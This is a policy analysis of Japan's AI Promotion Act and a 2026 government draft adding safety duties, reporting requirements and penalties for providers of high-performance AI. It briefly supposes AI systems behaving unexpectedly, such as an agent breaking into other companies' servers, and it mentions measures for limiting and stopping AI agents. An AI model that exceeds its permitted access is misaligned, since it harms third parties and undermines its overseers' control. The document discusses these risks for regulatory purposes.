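The evidence on adoption is more ambiguous. In Wang and Yokoyama's surveys across several countries, Japanese respondents scored among the highest on tests of AI knowledge but had the least confidence in their own understanding. Wang and Yokoyama found that people's reluctance stemmed mostly from a lack of trust. This fits a 2024 survey that the Cabinet Office cited to support the bill. Among people who did not want to use AI in future, or felt unable to, more than half gave reasons such as inaccuracy, danger, bias or poor privacy.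 Like the polls in the interim report, these findings could also support binding rules, but neither study tested whether such rules would increase the use of AI.

KeAi Publishing reports that after the Act passed, personal use of generative AI in Japan rose sharply and companies' trial use came close to international levels. But small firms still lagged behind large ones in using AI routinely. Wang's explanation is that promotional policies make it cheaper to try AI but don't supply the money, technical staff or managerial authority that a firm needs to reorganise its work. It is hard to know how much of the growth the Act caused, because AI products were improving quickly at the same time and people might have adopted them anyway.

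The defenders' other main argument is adaptability. The cabinet can revise the AI Basic Plan, and ministries can revise their guidelines, without asking the Diet to change the law. Wang and Yokoyama note that the plan's annual revision continued through a change of prime minister. Article 18 doesn't require a yearly revision, so annual updates depend on the government keeping up the practice.

This flexibility has a limit that matters for the chatbot example. A new plan can change the government's priorities, and a new guideline can recommend more safety testing, but neither can create a fine or force a company to hand over documents. The government would have to go back to the Diet for those powers. Wang and Yokoyama worry that a law built around promotion could make this harder, since officials and companies will have organised themselves around its original purpose. The panel's outline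 of November 2026 suggests that this obstacle can be overcome, though the Diet has yet to vote on a bill.

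## The Act in use, and the 2026 plan to add duties and penalties

On 19 December 2025, the AI Strategy Headquarters adopted the guidelines that Article 13 requires, according to One Asia Lawyers' newsletter on Japanese AI law (2026). The government also completed its first AI Basic Plan that month, in which it put AI at the centre of its investment in growth and "crisis management" and promised both to promote innovation and to respond to risks. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi immediately asked for a fuller version by the following summer, with investment targets, institutional reforms, training and a data strategy, as the Cabinet Office recorded in April 2026.

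The cabinet adopted this second plan on 14 July 2026. According to One Asia Lawyers, the government committed in the plan to an "active and constant" review of its AI rules, including the Act.

Supporters of the Act had praised this ability to revise policy quickly, but moving quickly left less time for consultation. The Japan Association of New Economy complained in June that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on the draft plan, and asked for about a month. It had made a similar complaint about the Article 13 guidelines.

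MIC and METI published version 1.2 of their business guidelines on 31 March 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026), they plan another update for March 2027 that will cover robots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). MIC has proposed separate advice for developers, providers and users on matters such as limiting an agent's permissions to those it needs and stopping it when something goes wrong.

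In August, a government expert panel approved draft principles for companies that develop or provide generative AI. The principles were meant to increase transparency amid growing concern about copyright. They are not legally binding and carry no penalties, and the Communist Party's newspaper *Shimbun Akahata* (2026) called them toothless and said they neglected rights holders.

### Inquiries that some companies did not answer

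The government also used Article 16, which lets it investigate harmful cases and give guidance. Some businesses did not cooperate with its inquiries, according to a Cabinet Office working group's draft outline of 18 November 2026. 日本時事新聞 reports that the group did not identify the businesses or the inquiries. It is therefore unclear whether the companies were Japanese or foreign, or whether the missing information mattered. The group was also arguing for new powers, so it had a reason to mention the lack of cooperation.

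Even so, this is direct evidence that concern for reputation doesn't always lead companies to cooperate. The LDP's working group had warned in 2024 that companies might withhold information in an emergency. The draft outline doesn't show that these inquiries concerned an emergency, but the Act treats a refusal the same way whether the request is routine or urgent.

The new working group had already discussed the problem at its first meeting, on 28 October. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), the minutes record a view that voluntary information gathering worked in only some areas, and that it might be time to require some disclosure by law. Members also questioned whether officials could use Article 16 to ask for a report when they merely feared harm. Another comment was that laws for particular industries mostly apply to the use of AI, which leaves the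 development and testing of models unregulated.

Officials were meanwhile becoming more worried about cyberattacks. *Japan Raises Concerns over Advanced AI, Urges Measures* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that MIC met telecommunications companies, broadcasters and local governments on 21 May to discuss the possible misuse of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is very good at finding weaknesses in computer systems.

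### The working group's proposal

The government set up the working group on the legal framework (制度の在り方検討ワーキンググループ) under an expert panel attached to the AI Strategy Headquarters. Three of the working group's seven members, Tonomura, Ikegai and the lawyer Jun Okada, had helped write the LDP's 2024 draft law. Professor Shishido of the University of Tokyo chairs the group, and the other three members are another academic, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren. As in 2024, the minutes don't attribute remarks to individual members.

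Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, told the first meeting that it was no longer enough to simply argue over whether to tighten or loosen regulation. On 9 November, Takaichi told an international conference on AI security that Japan would review the AI Act and related rules.

Two days later, officials showed the working group a plan that divided AI by performance and risks by type. They saw a strong need for binding rules only where a high-performance system poses one of a few specific risks. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to apply if, for example, a powerful model writes a defamatory article or a simple program misjudges a loan application. A powerful model that can help someone attack a power grid would fall under the new rules. Officials wanted to focus on providers because criminal law and industry laws already cover much of what users do.

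The group circulated its draft outline on 18 November without meeting in person. It limited the new rules to two kinds of risk that could seriously disrupt society:

- people misusing AI, particularly for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- AI behaving in ways that nobody expected

The group thought it inappropriate to regulate AI development and use as such, and saw "no need to change" the policy of promoting AI. It justified an exception for these risks partly by citing growing concern about them since the start of 2026. It also noted that the EU and California had already imposed duties on developers, and that some companies had not cooperated under Article 16. The 2025 panels had left room for new rules, so the group could propose binding duties without rejecting the panels' general approach.

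On 27 November, the working group took up the outline of a bill. Combining the draft with news reports on this outline gives the following sequence:

1. A provider must take measures to keep its service safe. According to a Kyodo News report relayed by the Chinese site IT之家 (2026), the AI should refuse to explain how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The provider must also prevent it from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers.
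2. The provider must report serious incidents and answer official requests for information.
3. If the government considers the safety measures inadequate, it recommends improvements.
4. If the provider ignores the recommendation, the government can issue an order.
5. If the provider disobeys the order, it faces a penalty.

The government could penalize a provider only for refusing to answer questions or disobeying an order. If a provider neglected its safeguards and a criminal then used its model to shut down a hospital network, the neglect itself would carry no penalty.

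This is a serious weakness when the first incident may be a catastrophe. The draft partly makes up for it by letting officials collect information when serious harm is merely likely, so they could order a provider to fix a dangerous model before anyone misused it. This works only if someone notices the danger in time. The group wanted to expand AISI's role but did not specify how far. At the October meeting, members had also raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties, but the draft rejects direct penalties and does not include emergency orders in its list of powers.

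The draft is also unclear about whether a provider would be penalized for concealing an incident. The group's list of planned provisions includes penalties for breaching the duty to report, but in its explanation the group justified penalties for providers that fail to comply with an official request or recommendation. If the bill follows the explanation, a provider that hid an incident would not risk a penalty until officials learned enough to ask about it.

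### What is still unconfirmed about the penalties

The working group did not give the type or maximum size of the penalties in its November draft. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year and on-site inspections. Neither Jiji Press nor the relayed Kyodo report mentions any of these, so they remain unconfirmed.

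Faisal also expects the government to submit the bill during the ordinary Diet session of 2027, which usually opens in January. Jiji Press gives no submission date, but reported on 27 November that the government still had to finalize the bill and wanted to do so early.

### Which AI services the law would cover

In the draft, the group proposed covering only AI capable of playing a central part in causing severe harm. It would consider exempting services whose design makes them low-risk, such as those built for one narrow purpose. A covered service would also need a certain level of use in Japan. The group set no figure for either test, but it did look at the thresholds in foreign laws:

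| Law | Training compute | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations or more | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California and other US state laws | 10^26 operations or more | $1 million |
| Japan's draft outline | Not set | Not set |

The American threshold is ten times higher, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's extra duties for models with "systemic risk" but would not count as a "frontier model" in California. The penalties differ even more. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, 3% is €300 million. If Faisal's figure is correct, Japan's maximum fine would be lower than California's, and a leading developer could easily afford it.

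A compute threshold is practical because developers can calculate, before they finish training, whether they will exceed it. But at the October meeting, a member expected the compute needed for a given level of ability to fall, and the minutes record a call to measure capabilities as well. The 2025 panels had raised much the same objection to thresholds based on size.

Measuring capabilities would reflect a model's danger more closely, but someone would have to decide which tests count and what score is too high. A developer might also not know whether the law covered its model until the model was nearly finished, which conflicts with the group's promise to make the criteria clear and predictable.

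When one company builds its service on another's model, the group considered it reasonable to place the safety duty on the model's supplier. It was wary of imposing the same duties on a company that only builds in a model whose supplier already has to keep it safe. This approach would spare most Japanese businesses that use AI in their products from those duties.

### What the companies told the group

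On 11 November, the working group heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had been a witness in 2024. According to Jiji Press, the bill's drafters apparently had these two companies in mind. The Cabinet Office did not publish the submissions from OpenAI and Sakana AI.

Anthropic told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient", and supported clear rules and government oversight for those building the most advanced models. The binding duties it suggested included reporting serious incidents and producing a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept the same model evaluation and report, and wanted Japan to count reports made under the Hiroshima AI Process towards any legal duty.

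Anthropic's support for binding law is notable because the law would cover the company. The proposal would also suit Anthropic commercially, since the company already reports under the Hiroshima process. The OECD doesn't verify those reports, so accepting them without further checks would give the government little more information than it has now.

Google advised against a "rigid approach" and asked the government to avoid duties that apply before a company releases an AI system. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit existing rules on reporting cyber incidents and to cover, for example, cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. It argued that safety standards should apply to every company, regardless of its size, its country or whether it publishes its model's weights.

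Google's limit on reporting would save companies work, but it would exclude near misses and harm abroad, which are often the best warning of what could happen in Japan. The group's draft is broader, since it lets the government request information when serious harm is likely. Duties before release are harder to avoid than Google's request suggests, because if a model must refuse to help with biological weapons from its first day in use, the developer has to train and test it beforehand. That doesn't require the government to approve the release, and the draft doesn't list a power to do so.

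SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, asked the government to request only necessary information and to protect trade secrets. It also wanted the rules to work equally well wherever a provider or its servers are located, because companies in Japan would otherwise carry an unfair share of the burden.

The working group adopted several of these points. It promised to align the rules with foreign law, take account of trade secrets and avoid duplicate reporting. It also wrote that the rules should "naturally" cover foreign services with enough use in Japan. Members had raised some of the same concerns in October, so the companies may not have caused these choices.

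### The chatbot provider again

Under the existing Act, a foreign company whose companion chatbot encourages self-harm risks at most a public warning. Under the 2026 plan, if the chatbot were capable enough and had enough Japanese users to meet the plan's tests, officials could demand the company's internal safety records and penalize it if it did not respond. They could also recommend changes such as age checks, order the company to make them if it did not act, and penalize it if it disobeyed the order.

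However, the chatbot would also have to pose one of the specified risks. When the government set up the working group, it referred to unexpected AI behaviour that seriously endangers people's lives or bodies, which could include encouraging self-harm. But the November draft is limited to events that seriously disrupt society. Several cases of self-harm might not meet that test, in which case the new powers would not apply.

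If the chatbot runs on another company's model, the safety duty might also fall mainly on the model's supplier. The supplier could be a company that responds to inquiries, but the feature that harmed users might come from the chatbot provider's own design.

### Foreign companies, open-weight models and investment

Even if the law covered the chatbot, Japan might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or assets in the country. Members of the working group worried that rules the government could not enforce abroad would burden mainly domestic companies. The draft makes clear that the law should apply to foreign services, but it doesn't explain how Japan would enforce an order against a company that ignores it, and it doesn't list a power to block a service.

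Enforcement should be easier against large American developers with subsidiaries and business customers in Japan, because these developers have more to lose by ignoring an order. They are also more likely to cooperate without one. According to an earlier Kyodo report relayed by IT之家 (2026), the government wanted to be able to act against malicious companies that refuse to talk to it, but such companies may have no presence in Japan.

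Open-weight models pose a different problem because their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Members asked what the government could do when nobody knew who had developed such a model. The draft places duties on companies that provide AI services, so it could cover a company that offers a powerful open-weight model online. But a criminal could download the model and run it privately without a provider, and an order to the developer would not make that copy safe, even if the government knew who the developer was.

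Members also feared that companies would become overly cautious if they could not tell whether the law applied to them. The group's narrow list of risks and its lighter treatment of companies that use other firms' models should reduce this problem. Japanese developers trying to build more capable models still face it, because they don't yet know where the government will set the threshold. The members' comments are predictions, so it is uncertain how much this would reduce investment.

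### Removing rules that hinder AI use

Japan is preparing stricter rules for a few providers but has continued to relax rules that affect many more. On 10 July 2026, the upper house passed a law that eases limits on using personal data for AI development and strengthens safeguards against misuse, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). In May, the LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) called for a shift from debating how strong regulation should be to the "design of trust". Shiozaki made a similar point when he opened the working group in October.

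Another government panel on AI and digital reform met for the first time on 24 November, 日本時事新聞 reports. It is considering how far AI may do work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. It is also examining who should be responsible for contracts that AI agents make, such as an order that exceeds the user's budget. The panel planned to meet again on 3 December and to settle its basic approach by the end of the year.
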